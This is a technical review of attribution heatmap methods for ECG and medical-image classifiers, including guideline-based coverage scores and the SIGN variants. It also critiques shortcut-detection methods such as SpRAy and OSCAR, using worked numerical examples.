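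Any doubts about the mask also apply to all these scores. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) points out that the misses in a pointing game may be the most informative, because they can reveal that a classifier uses the background. Arras and colleagues reduced this problem by using computer-generated scenes and questions such as what material the small cyan sphere is made of. The plain background contains no useful information, and only one object answers the question, so relevance elsewhere is much more likely to be an error. With ECGs, there is no guarantee that the signal outside the mask is uninformative.

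Erasing all attribution outside the mask also maximizes any location score. Geiger and colleagues did this to Integrated Gradients maps, then replaced image pixels in order of their attribution in the edited maps. If the classifiers had relied mainly on the regions inside the masks, their confidence should have dropped quickly, but it didn't on any of the three datasets. Geiger and colleagues could not tell whether the classifiers were using information outside the masks or whether the altered images had become too unlike real ones for the test to work.

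## Which methods agree with the guidelines on ECGs, and why signal size misleads the others

Gumpfer and colleagues scored 13 attribution methods against their guideline masks for atrioventricular block, ischaemia, and left and right bundle branch block. They applied every method to the same four networks, one per condition, and the same recordings. The table orders the methods by worst-case coverage. Amplitude dependence is the correlation between the size of the relevance and the size of the voltage, averaged over the four conditions.

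| Method | Amplitude dependence | Mean normalised coverage | Worst-case coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε, SIGN variant | 0.16 | 60.7% | 41.5% |
| SmoothGrad, SIGN variant | 0.03 | 29.5% | 22.9% |
| Gradient, SIGN variant | 0.08 | 45.4% | 22.8% |
| Gradient times input | 0.57 | 53.6% | 15.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.02 | 17.1% | −2.9% |
| GradSHAP | 0.33 | 45.9% | −5.5% |
| LRP-αβ | 0.43 | 47.9% | −6.9% |
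| Gradient | 0.07 | 36.3% | −8.6% |
| VarGrad | −0.24 | 15.4% | −11.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 35.6% | −14.6% |
| SmoothGrad times input | 0.65 | 30.6% | −33.4% |
| DeepSHAP | 0.32 | 44.2% | −37.7% |
| LRP-ε | 0.67 | 39.4% | −54.0% |
| *The ECG itself as a heatmap* | 1.00 | 6.5% | −33.1% |

LRP-αβ is a version of LRP that treats positive and negative signals separately.

Only the three SIGN variants and gradient times input do better than random numbers on all four conditions. The other nine methods do worse than random numbers on at least one. SmoothGrad falls short by only three points, which retraining the network might easily reverse, but LRP-ε falls short by 54.

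LRP-ε is also the most uneven method. It would look nearly perfect if tested only on bundle branch blocks, where it scores 95.6% (right) and 91.0% (left), but it scores 24.9% on atrioventricular block and −54.0% on ischaemia.

The combined histograms show that, for most methods that multiply by the input, the missing relevance concentrates on the R-peak and the T wave whatever the condition. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad times input therefore also fall below chance on atrioventricular block, at −9.0% and −7.6%. Even on the bundle branch blocks, these methods tend to mark a single point, usually the R-peak, while the SIGN variants spread relevance along the QRS complex. Gumpfer and colleagues prefer the spread because doctors recognise these conditions by the shape of the complex. Coverage doesn't measure this difference because the mask includes the whole complex.

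Amplitude dependence predicts failure only moderately well. On ischaemia, the rank correlation between a method's amplitude dependence and its normalised coverage is about −0.5 across the 13 methods. Gradient times input follows the voltage closely but still scores above chance, while DeepSHAP follows it much less but ranks second to last.

### Who invented the SIGN variants

Gumpfer and several co-authors proposed SIGN themselves in 2023. They developed it on photographs, and their code on GitHub uses two large image collections, ImageNet and Places. The researchers disclose this in the ECG paper and add that they ran every method through the same pipeline, which they fixed in advance and have published.

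Using the same pipeline for every method rules out special treatment of one, but the pipeline's design can still suit some methods better than others. For example, it ranks methods by their worst case. If it ranked them by mean coverage, the SIGN variant of LRP-ε would still come first, but the SIGN variant of SmoothGrad would drop from second place to eleventh. The pipeline also counts only positive relevance, which matters a good deal for the plain gradient. I would give more weight to a replication by a group with no method of its own in the comparison than to further checks on the same four networks.

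### How voltage gets into the heatmap

Suppose an R-peak measures 1.5 mV and the network's score has a slope of 0.1 there. A reading in the ST segment measures only 0.1 mV, but the score's slope there is 0.8, so the score is eight times as sensitive to the ST reading as to the R-peak.

| | R-peak | ST reading |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 1.5 mV | 0.1 mV |
| Slope | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Gradient times input | 0.15 | 0.08 |
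| Gradient, SIGN variant | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Gradient times input ranks the R-peak first because the R-peak's voltage is 15 times as large as the ST reading's, which outweighs a slope an eighth as steep. Integrated Gradients with a flat reference also multiplies by the voltage. The SIGN variant instead multiplies each slope by +1 or −1, so it ranks the ST reading first.

After rescaling, the 0.05 filter removes any relevance below 5% of the highest value, so it can delete a small reading's relevance entirely. If both slopes were 0.8 and the ST reading were 0.05 mV, gradient times input would give the ST reading a thirtieth (about 3%) of the R-peak's relevance, and the filter would delete it. The SIGN variant would give both readings the same relevance, so the filter would keep both.

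A heatmap that simply follows voltage can easily look medically sensible. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* used Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients and found 61.4% of the relevance on the QRS complex, which it describes as matching clinical expectations. But when Gumpfer and colleagues used the ECG itself as a heatmap, 60.7% of it fell in the QRS mask for patients with right bundle branch block and 46.5% for patients with left bundle branch block. The two studies used different patients and different boundaries, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show that voltage alone can put roughly 61% of a heatmap on the QRS complex.

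The arrhythmia study also tested its heatmaps by removing the top 20% of features, which lowered the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for a random ranking. A ranking by voltage would have been a harder and more informative comparison.

### How much the multiplication costs

Three of the methods, including LRP-ε, come in versions that differ only in what they multiply by. PyPI's *Extended variant of ZeNNit with SIGNed explanations*, the download page for the researchers' software, describes the SIGN variant as LRP-ε with a different rule for the input layer. The two calculations are the same until they reach that layer, where ordinary LRP-ε multiplies by the voltage and the SIGN variant multiplies by the voltage's sign.

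The table shows raw coverage on ischaemia, where chance level is 38.1%.

| | No multiplication | Multiplied by the sign | Multiplied by the voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 32.8% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 36.3% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| LRP-ε | – | 63.8% | 4.6% |

The last two columns agree on which readings have positive relevance, because a voltage and its sign are either both positive or both negative. They differ only in whether the size of the voltage counts. Including size lowers the result by 59 percentage points for LRP-ε and 35 for SmoothGrad, but only about 5 for the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by the voltage even gives a better result than not multiplying it, whereas we would expect a worse one if voltage were the only problem.

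Gumpfer and colleagues suggest that gradient times input performs better because it doesn't subtract a reference input. I doubt this is the main reason, because SmoothGrad times input doesn't subtract one either, and its normalised coverage on ischaemia is −33.4%. And if the reference is a flat line at zero, Integrated Gradients subtracts only zeros, which leaves the input unchanged.

The poor result for LRP-ε may be partly due to the choice of ε. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP-ε and gradient times input give the same values in a ReLU network if ε is negligible. Gumpfer and colleagues used a large ε, half the standard deviation of $x$, which makes units that receive a weak signal lose most of their relevance as it is passed back towards the input. If ε is 0.1, a unit that receives a total of 0.05 passes on 0.05 / 0.15, or a third, while a unit that receives 2 passes on 95%. So if the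 four networks use only ReLUs, LRP-ε with a tiny ε should score about 15.5% on ischaemia instead of −54.0%. It would be worth testing this before ruling out LRP-ε for ECGs.

### A flat line or a healthy heart

It is tempting to call the preference for tall waves a bias and leave it there. But a contribution relative to a flat line is a legitimate quantity, and a method that calculates it correctly hasn't made a mistake. Take a network whose score is exactly

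$$f = 0.1 \times \text{R-peak} + 0.8 \times \text{ST level}$$

with both measured in millivolts. For the patient above, the score is 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23. If someone asks why the score is 0.23 and not the 0 it would be for a flat line, the right answer is that the R-peak supplied 65% of it.

A doctor who asks why the network reported ischaemia wants a different comparison, between this ECG and a healthy one. Suppose the same patient in good health would have the same R-peak and an ST level of zero. The healthy ECG would score 0.15, and the 0.08 difference from the patient's actual score would come entirely from the ST segment.

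| Reference input | R-peak | ST reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| The same patient without ischaemia | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The mistake is therefore to treat an answer to the first question as an answer to the second. A flat line is also a strange choice to represent "no disease", because on a real monitor it means the heart's electrical activity has stopped or the electrodes have come off.

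Geiger and colleagues set out what a better reference input should look like in medicine. They require three things:

1. The network finds no evidence of the disease in it.
2. It is a realistic medical recording or image.
3. It is close to the patient's own.

They call this *semantic missingness*. A black image or a flat line usually meets at most the first condition. GradSHAP uses random training examples, which meet the second but not the third. This can cause large errors on ECGs whose beats aren't aligned, because one patient's ST segment may coincide with another's R-peak. The difference is then 0.1 − 1.5 = −1.4 mV, most of which comes from the other patient.

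Geiger and colleagues point out a worse problem, which arises when a disease shows up as a missing signal. In pressure recordings of the esophagus, low values can mean that normal muscle contractions are absent. A reference of zeros is also low there, so the difference between input and reference vanishes where the disease is.

On an ECG, atrial fibrillation does this by removing the P wave. Where the P wave should be, the patient's reading and the flat line's are both about 0, so the relevance is about 0. Suppose we replace the flat line with a healthy version of the ECG that has a P wave of 0.1 mV at that point. Suppose also that the slope is −2, negative because a P wave lowers the score for atrial fibrillation. The relevance is then (0 − 0.1) × −2 = +0.2, so the missing wave counts as evidence for atrial fibrillation.

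### What a healthy reference can hide

Geiger and colleagues propose generating the healthy version of the patient's image with a second network and using it as the reference for Integrated Gradients. They tried two kinds of generator. One compresses the image into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier predicts a healthy patient, and expands the code back into an image. The other adds noise to the image, then removes it in a way that steers the result towards healthy examples, without using the classifier.

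They also prove that if the reference is a perfect healthy version of the patient's image, differing only in the diseased parts, all the relevance falls on those parts. This is because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference from the reference, which is zero everywhere else. But the result holds whatever the network has learned. If the reference changes only the ST segment, all the relevance must fall on the ST segment, even for a network that mostly detects electrical interference. Coverage of 100% would then result from the choice of reference and would not be evidence about the network.

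The total relevance reveals such a network because, by completeness, it equals the difference between the patient's score and the healthy version's. If the network relies on interference and the healthy version still contains it, the score will hardly fall, and the total will be close to zero. Such a reference also fails Geiger and colleagues' first condition, since it still contains what the network uses as evidence of the disease. Researchers who use a healthy reference should therefore report how far the score falls. Rescaling each heatmap to a maximum of 1 before calculating coverage, as Gumpfer and colleagues do, would hide how small the total was.

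Real generators are imperfect, so Geiger and colleagues also prove that the error in the heatmap can't exceed a constant times the distance between the reference and the perfect one. This bound limits the worst case but doesn't guarantee that the closer of two references gives the better map. In an artificial dataset where they knew the perfect reference, the maps got steadily worse as the reference moved away from it. On their three medical datasets, generated references also did better than standard ones.

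None of the three datasets contains ECGs, which add the problem of timing. If the R-peak in the generated ECG comes a few milliseconds early or late, the two ECGs can differ by a millivolt on the steep sides of the QRS complex. The tall waves would then reappear in the heatmap. To avoid this, a researcher could align the generated ECG with the patient's first, or change only the ST segment and copy the rest from the patient's ECG.

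Another option is to show doctors the healthy version next to the patient's ECG, without a heatmap. But in the user survey for *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (2025), medical professionals preferred heatmaps to such "what-if" recordings because heatmaps fitted better with how they read ECGs. A heatmap with a healthy reference keeps that format.

### What the sign adds

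Coverage on ischaemia is 32.8% for the plain gradient and 52.2% for its SIGN variant. Apart from readings of exactly zero, the two differ only in sign, so the gap arises because only positive relevance counts, not because of signal size.

Suppose ischaemia has lowered the ST segment to −0.1 mV and the network correctly raises its score as the segment sinks further. The slope of the score against voltage is then negative, say −0.8. The slopes for the rest of the beat are also made up.

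| | R-peak | ST reading | T wave | Coverage of the ST segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 1.5 mV | −0.1 mV | 0.3 mV | |
| Slope | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Gradient, positive part | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| Gradient, absolute value | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 73% |
| SIGN variant, positive part | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 73% |
| Gradient times input, positive part | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 28% |

The gradient gave the ST segment by far the strongest relevance, but the scoring rule discarded it because it was negative. Multiplying by the sign of the voltage turns −0.8 into +0.8, so the rule counts it. Multiplying by the voltage itself also makes the relevance positive, but smaller, which helps explain why gradient times input does better on ischaemia than the gradient alone. If the ST segment were raised instead, the gradient would be positive and the rule would count it in full.

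Gumpfer and colleagues keep only positive relevance because they want the evidence that supports the diagnosis. That makes sense for contributions, where a positive value means that a reading raised the score. But a positive slope means that a higher voltage would raise the score, so the supporting evidence in a lowered ST segment has a negative slope and is discarded.

So the rule judges the plain gradient on information it was not meant to provide. Many saliency maps show absolute values, and with those the gradient and its SIGN variant would have the same coverage on any dataset. Adding a row for absolute values to the table would take little work, because the amplitude correlations already use absolute relevance. I expect the gradient would score higher, perhaps above chance on every condition.

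This doesn't make the SIGN variant pointless. Absolute values can't separate evidence for a diagnosis from evidence against it, and the SIGN variant tries to. Away from zero, its formula is the slope of the score with respect to the *size* of the reading:

$$\mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial |x_i|}$$

A positive value from the SIGN variant of the gradient means that the score would rise if the reading moved further from zero. This comes close to the guideline criterion for ischaemia, which is whether the ST segment deviates upwards or downwards from the flat line. The variant's values are still sensitivities, and in the earlier example, where they are 0.1 and 0.8, they don't add up to any change in the score.

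The SIGN variant also depends heavily on where zero is. With a slope of 0.8, a reading of +0.01 mV gets a relevance of +0.8 and a reading of −0.01 mV gets −0.8, while gradient times input would move only from +0.008 to −0.008. In a flat stretch of the ECG near zero, a little noise can therefore flip the sign of the SIGN variant's relevance from one reading to the next without making it any smaller.

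A shifted zero can cause more systematic errors. Gumpfer and colleagues subtract a moving average from each recording to remove slow drift. If most of the waves point upwards, that average lies above the flat line, so subtracting it pushes the flat parts below zero, say to −0.1 mV. An ST segment raised by 0.05 mV then sits at −0.05 mV, and a correct slope of +0.8 becomes a relevance of −0.8, which the scoring rule discards. The software has a threshold, mu, which its example on PyPI sets to 0. On ECGs, it would be sensible to check that mu matches the level of the flat line in each lead.

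### Why other ECG comparisons favour other methods

Other groups have compared attribution methods on ECGs and reached different conclusions. Suh and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM. *Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations* reports that Göttling and colleagues tested 13 methods on their own network and chose deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2025) compared nine methods in *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps* and found that none was best overall, although some were clearly inferior.

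| Comparison | What the networks predict | What makes a heatmap good | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Premature beats | It marks the abnormal beat, and flattening the marked parts lowers the score | Grad-CAM |
| Wagner and colleagues | Heights of waves | It marks the right wave in the right lead | Gradient |
| Storås and colleagues | Intervals and heights of waves | Experts approve, and a perturbation test confirms it | Depends on the measurement |
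| Gumpfer and colleagues | Four heart conditions | It marks the part of the beat in the guideline | LRP-ε, SIGN variant |

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies tested different methods. Gumpfer and colleagues left out Grad-CAM, and Suh and colleagues included neither SmoothGrad nor any SIGN variant. One name can also cover very different methods. Gumpfer and colleagues tested three versions of LRP, and one ranked at the top while another ranked at the bottom, so a low score for "LRP" in another study is weak evidence about LRP in general.

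The reference matters more, because Suh and colleagues' mask covers the whole abnormal beat, from halfway after the previous R-peak to halfway before the next. A method that marks only the R-peak of that beat scores a hit in the pointing game, whatever part of the beat the network uses. Their benchmark therefore tests whether a method finds the right beat, but it can't detect when a method marks the wrong part of that beat, which is the failure Gumpfer and colleagues measured.

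Grad-CAM's lead comes almost entirely from its score for overlap with the abnormal beat, where it is far ahead and its broad maps are an advantage. The other new score, the degradation score, measures how the network's confidence falls as short stretches of the signal are replaced with their mean. If the heatmap is good, confidence falls quickly when the most relevant stretches are replaced first and slowly when the least relevant are replaced first.

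| Method | Degradation score |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.888 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.885 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.883 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.879 |
| Gradient times input | 0.875 |
| Gradient | 0.346 |
| Random heatmap | 0.004 |

Five methods are nearly tied, and four of them multiply by the input or by its difference from a reference. The plain gradient is far behind. Suh and colleagues used its absolute values, so signs can't be the reason this time.

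A more likely reason is how they damage the signal. They replace each stretch of 16 readings, or 64 milliseconds, with its mean. This flattens a QRS complex but hardly changes a part that is already flat. For example, an ST segment at a steady 0.1 mV stays the same because its mean is also 0.1 mV. A heatmap that correctly marked such a segment would get no credit, so this test favours methods that mark tall, steep waves. That may be fair for premature beats, many of which have an unusual QRS complex, but it would be a poor test for ischaemia.

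In Suh and colleagues' results, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation have identical scores to four decimal places on all three measures. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on its way through the network, so its maps should differ from the gradient's. The most likely explanation is that the software never applied this extra rule and calculated the plain gradient twice. The figures for Guided Backpropagation, and perhaps for Guided Grad-CAM, are therefore unreliable, but those for Grad-CAM itself aren't affected.

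### When experts and tests disagree

Storås and colleagues had medical experts judge the heatmaps and also ran a perturbation test, and the two often disagreed. The experts assessed plausibility while the test measured faithfulness, so they would be expected to disagree if the network doesn't measure an ECG the way a doctor does.

There is some evidence that such networks don't use the features doctors use. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* describes a network that also measured intervals and heights. Doctors estimate the heart rate from the time between two R-peaks, but the network used other features and still got a relatively good estimate. This is possible because the heart rate also affects the shape of a single beat, for example by changing how soon the T wave follows the QRS complex. An expert would probably reject an accurate heatmap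 of this network, because it would mark features doctors don't use to estimate the heart rate, and might approve an inaccurate one that marked the R-peaks.

For some tasks, experts have nothing to compare a heatmap with. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues trained a network to predict a patient's sex from the ECG and showed doctors its Grad-CAM heatmaps. From the doctors' feedback, the researchers concluded that the maps gave doctors no meaningful information and weren't useful in the clinic. Grad-CAM also won Suh and colleagues' benchmark, but premature beats stand out on the trace, so a broad patch of colour in the right place is easy to understand. Doctors don't normally read a patient's sex from an ECG, and they can't learn how to from a patch of colour.

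Storås, Mæland and colleagues recommend trying several methods to find the best one for each use. That is reasonable if the methods are compared with a test, since choosing whichever heatmap looks best is risky. Gumpfer and colleagues have already built such a test for the conditions they studied, and their public code works with any attribution method. The obvious next experiment is to run Grad-CAM and deep Taylor decomposition on the same four networks with the same masks, and to score the plain gradient by its absolute values.

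## Finding shortcuts the guideline does not mention

When relevance falls outside the reference mask, the network may be using a valid sign that the guideline omits, or it may be using electrical interference or a mark that one hospital's machine leaves on every recording.

More test recordings from the same source won't settle this, because a shortcut works on them too. Delzer and Bender (2026) show how large the effect can be in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but responded to unrelated signals.) They trained a network to find breast cancer in microscope images from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour. In the training data, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. The network was right on 99.0% of validation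 images with the same imbalance, but on only 55.3% of test images in which each combination of hospital and tissue was equally common. A network that used only colour would score about 98% and 50% on these two sets.

Delzer and Bender could build the balanced test because they already knew that the hospital mattered. Someone who doesn't know what to balance has to find the shortcut first.

### Why people miss shortcuts they don't suspect

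In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues cast doubt on using heatmaps to find unknown shortcuts. They trained some networks on X-rays and dog photographs in which an artefact, such as a small tag or a blurred background, appeared with one class, and others on clean images. They then compared the two groups' explanations to see whether the explanations would alert a user who didn't know which artefact to look for. They tested heatmaps, concept-based explanations, and methods that list the most influential training images.

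None of these was reliable when the artefact was unknown, and they did worst on artefacts that are hard to see, such as the blur. Heatmaps also raised false alarms by highlighting artefacts that the network didn't use.

The artefact may be missing from the images a user happens to check. If 5% of images have a tag, a user who looks at ten random heatmaps has about a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) of seeing no tag. Heatmaps only mark locations, so they may not reveal a blur or colour cast that covers the whole image. Some shortcuts may also be invisible to people. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, note that networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't say which features reveal it.

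### What gave the COVID-19 detectors away

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that recognised COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another, so the networks could use any difference between the collections as a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data assembled this way and investigated what the networks had learned.

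The networks did almost perfectly on new images from the same collections and much worse on images from elsewhere. The drop alone didn't show what was wrong, but the heatmaps suggested possible causes. Besides the lungs, they highlighted the edges of the images and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the left or right side.

The highlighted letters might not have affected the networks' scores, so DeGrave and colleagues also changed the images. They trained a generator to turn X-rays without COVID-19 into ones that resembled the COVID-19 collection, and the generator altered the letters along with the lungs. They also swapped letters between images by hand, which changed the networks' scores.

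Testing on outside data alone would not have been enough even to warn of shortcuts because, as DeGrave and colleagues point out, a shortcut may keep working at a new hospital. If both hospitals use a portable machine for their sickest patients, for example, a network that recognises the machine will do well at both.

### Clustering the heatmaps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) is meant for people who, unlike DeGrave and colleagues, don't have a good idea of where to look for shortcuts. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced it in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). It sorts the heatmaps of a whole dataset into groups, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. In their best-known example, a classifier recognised many horses by a photographer's copyright tag at the bottom of the picture. When they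 pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

The procedure works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class, and shrink the heatmaps to make the comparison faster and less sensitive to detail.
2. Calculate how similar each pair of heatmaps is, and keep only each heatmap's links to its nearest neighbours.
3. Use the links to describe each heatmap by a few numbers, chosen so that closely linked heatmaps get similar numbers.
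4. Cluster these numbers with a program, or plot them in two dimensions and outline the groups by eye.
5. Have someone who knows the subject work out what the images in each group share.

A common measure of similarity between heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Suppose each heatmap has only two parts, the corner with the tag and the animal. Two heatmaps of (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) both mark the corner, and with σ = 0.3 their similarity is 0.89. The similarity between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which marks the animal, is about 0.00001, so the two kinds of heatmap are practically unconnected.

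The third step puts the similarities in a matrix $S$ and calculates $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each heatmap's total similarity to the others. If the heatmaps form separate groups with no links between them, $L$ has one eigenvalue of zero for each group, and all heatmaps in a group have the same values in the eigenvectors for the smallest eigenvalues. With real data the groups are never quite separate, but heatmaps from the same group still have similar values. This also works for long or curved groups, which simpler clustering programs tend to split.

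### How well the clustering held up

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on five image collections, each with a known shortcut. They made two versions of each collection except Follicles, with different imbalances, and trained a network on each. In these versions, the rarest combinations of class and shortcut made up 1% of the data, or ten images out of 1,000. The last column of the table shows how many of the images SpRAy put in each group belonged there, from the worst group to the best.

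| Task | Shortcut | Versions with usable groups | Images in the right group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares: is the small square bright? | Brightness of the background | 2 of 2 | 82–100% |
| Follicles: is the ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle | 1 of 1 | 63–97% |
| Camelyon17: is there cancer? | Colour cast of the hospital | 1 of 2 | 65–100% |
| CelebA: is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark | 1 of 2 | 20–99% |
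| CelebA: is the person blond? | Gender | 0 of 2 | – |

SpRAy was reliable only for background brightness, by far the simplest shortcut. Its unreliability on the watermark is the most surprising result, since its original success was finding a copyright tag. But that tag was either present or absent, whereas every CelebA image had a watermark and only its opacity varied. For one rare combination with ten images, SpRAy produced a group of 30, only six of which belonged there.

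Even these results depended a good deal on human judgment. Clustering programs almost never found usable groups, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and outlined the groups by eye on plots. They computed relevance for the channels of an inner network layer instead of for pixels, and the choice of layer mattered most. An early layer worked best for the background brightness, and the last layers for the other shortcuts. One of the two plotting methods tended to break up large groups, which could mislead someone who doesn't know how many to expect. They knew what they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same groups.

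Some of the failures may have been discoveries, though. In the cancer images, SpRAy grouped a few pictures with a black bar across them instead of sorting by colour. The bar occurred only in healthy tissue, so it was a possible shortcut that nobody had planned. In the blond-hair task, SpRAy often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count both results as distractions because they needed labels for the planned shortcut, and they didn't test whether the networks used the bar or the background. Both results would be worth following up for someone looking for unknown shortcuts.

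Aligning the beats of an ECG before clustering would blur any interference. Averaging the relevance of each inner-layer channel over time makes alignment unnecessary, because the result shows which patterns mattered regardless of when they occurred.

### Testing a suspected attribute

SpRAy leaves it to the viewer to decide whether a group means anything. OSCAR, the method that Achara and colleagues propose, replaces that judgement with a statistical test, but it needs to know which attribute to test, such as the patient's sex. It compares three networks:

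- The *audited network* is the one under suspicion.
- The *balanced network* learns the same task from data in which the attribute and the diagnosis are unrelated, or nearly so.
- The *attribute network* learns to predict the attribute itself.

OSCAR divides every test image into the same blocks, averages the relevance in each block, and ranks the blocks from most to least important. The median rank of each block over all images gives one ranking per network. If the audited network uses the patient's sex, its ranking should resemble that of the attribute network. But the two could also agree because both look at the middle of the picture, as any sensible network would. OSCAR therefore removes whatever the balanced network's ranking can explain:

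$$r_{TA \cdot B} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\, r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between two rankings, and $T$, $A$ and $B$ stand for the audited, attribute and balanced networks. Suppose the balanced network's ranking correlates at 0.6 with the audited network's and at 0.5 with the attribute network's. If the audited and attribute networks' rankings correlate at 0.8, the corrected value is 0.72. If they correlate at 0.3, the corrected value is zero, because the balanced network accounts for all of the resemblance.

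OSCAR tests whether a correlation could be due to chance by shuffling the blocks 10,000 times and recalculating it each time. This test is probably too lenient, because shuffling treats blocks as interchangeable, while neighbouring blocks actually have similar relevance. The problem is greater with Grad-CAM, which the main experiments used. For a ResNet-50 and images of 224 × 224 pixels, a Grad-CAM map has only 7 × 7 positions before upsampling. The grids have more blocks than that, so they contain less independent evidence than the number of blocks suggests. The size of the correlation, and how it changes with the training data, is more informative than the p-value.

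Achara and colleagues tried OSCAR on hair colour and gender in portraits, on fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and on Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. They trained the audited networks on data in which the two attributes almost always went together. Of the 10,000 training portraits, for example, only 25 showed blond men and 25 showed women who weren't blond. With ResNet-50 networks, the corrected correlation was about 0.96 for portraits, 0.91 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. As they raised the share of such exceptions to 40%, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and below zero for portraits, as it should if it measures reliance on the shortcut.

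They also tried the common alternative of checking whether a simple classifier can predict the attribute from the network's inner activations. On X-rays, the classifier predicted the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.924 for the audited network and 0.909 for the balanced one. Both networks contain the information, so its presence doesn't show that a network uses it for the diagnosis.

OSCAR can also map which blocks contribute most to the correlation. To test whether the maps matter, Achara and colleagues weakened the marked areas inside the network and strengthened the areas that network shared with the balanced one. On the portraits, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy for the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender from 20.8% to 74.8%, while scrambled maps gave 21.1%. On the X-rays, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and with a different architecture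 it fell slightly. Achara and colleagues suggest that the fluid doesn't have a fixed place on an X-ray, so a single map can't separate it from the signs of a patient's sex.

### Shortcuts that change place

OSCAR's median rank can also miss a shortcut that appears in fewer than half of the images. Suppose a tag appears in a particular block in 40% of images and makes that block the most important one, while the block ranks eighth in the rest. Its median rank is eight, the same as it would be without the tag.

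Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, object that their own group's earlier method pools the images and so assumes that a shortcut sits in the same place in all of them. They use the same three networks but calculate the corrected correlation for each image separately. This gives each image a shortcut map, which shows the blocks that link the audited network to the attribute network, and a task map, which shows the blocks that link the audited network to the balanced network.

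Two methods group the pairs of maps. K-means assigns each image to one group. Non-negative matrix factorisation describes each image as a mixture of a few recurring patterns, so an image can belong partly to several groups. Most of the experiments used eight groups.

To check that the groups are useful, Achara and colleagues learned them from half of the test images, measured the network's error rate in each group, and used those rates to predict errors in the other half. On all five datasets, the fifth of the images with the highest predicted risk contained well over a fifth of the errors. In one group of portraits, the ten images that fitted best included nine of men and eight of blond people, and the network got nine of the ten wrong. But ten images is a small sample, and Achara and colleagues chose to show the two of the eight groups with the highest error rates.

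They also masked one eighth of each image, using the shortcut map, the task map or random blocks to choose what to hide. The table shows the change in a ResNet's accuracy, in percentage points, when the maps came from the groups.

| Dataset | Shortcut blocks hidden | Task blocks hidden | Random blocks hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits (CelebA) | −0.7 | −10.5 | −2.4 |
| Birds on land or water backgrounds (Waterbirds) | +1.3 | −26.5 | −8.7 |
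| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | +0.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| Breast cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | −4.1 | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC2019) | −0.3 | −2.5 | −3.6 |

On the first three datasets, the network needed the task blocks but not the shortcut blocks. On the cancer tissue, it made little difference which blocks were hidden, and on the skin lesions, random blocks mattered more than the task blocks. In these last two datasets, the attribute was the source of the images. The source affects staining, resolution or colour throughout the picture, so a map of blocks is unsuitable for finding this kind of shortcut.

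The shortcut masks also did little to improve fairness. If the network had depended on those blocks, hiding them should have narrowed the gap in accuracy between the best and worst combinations of class and attribute. The gap narrowed by 5.9 points on the X-rays but widened on the other four datasets. Masking can disrupt a network's predictions regardless of what it hides, so Achara and colleagues also adjusted the network's internal activations. Weakening activations in the shortcut areas while strengthening those in the task areas narrowed the average gap on all five datasets, although for the ResNet on X-rays it narrowed by only 0.1 points.

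A marked block may be one the network doesn't rely on, because a block contributes to the correlation when the audited and attribute networks both rank it lower than expected, as well as when both rank it higher. Achara and colleagues therefore warn against reading the maps as a measure of importance or as proof of what causes the prediction.

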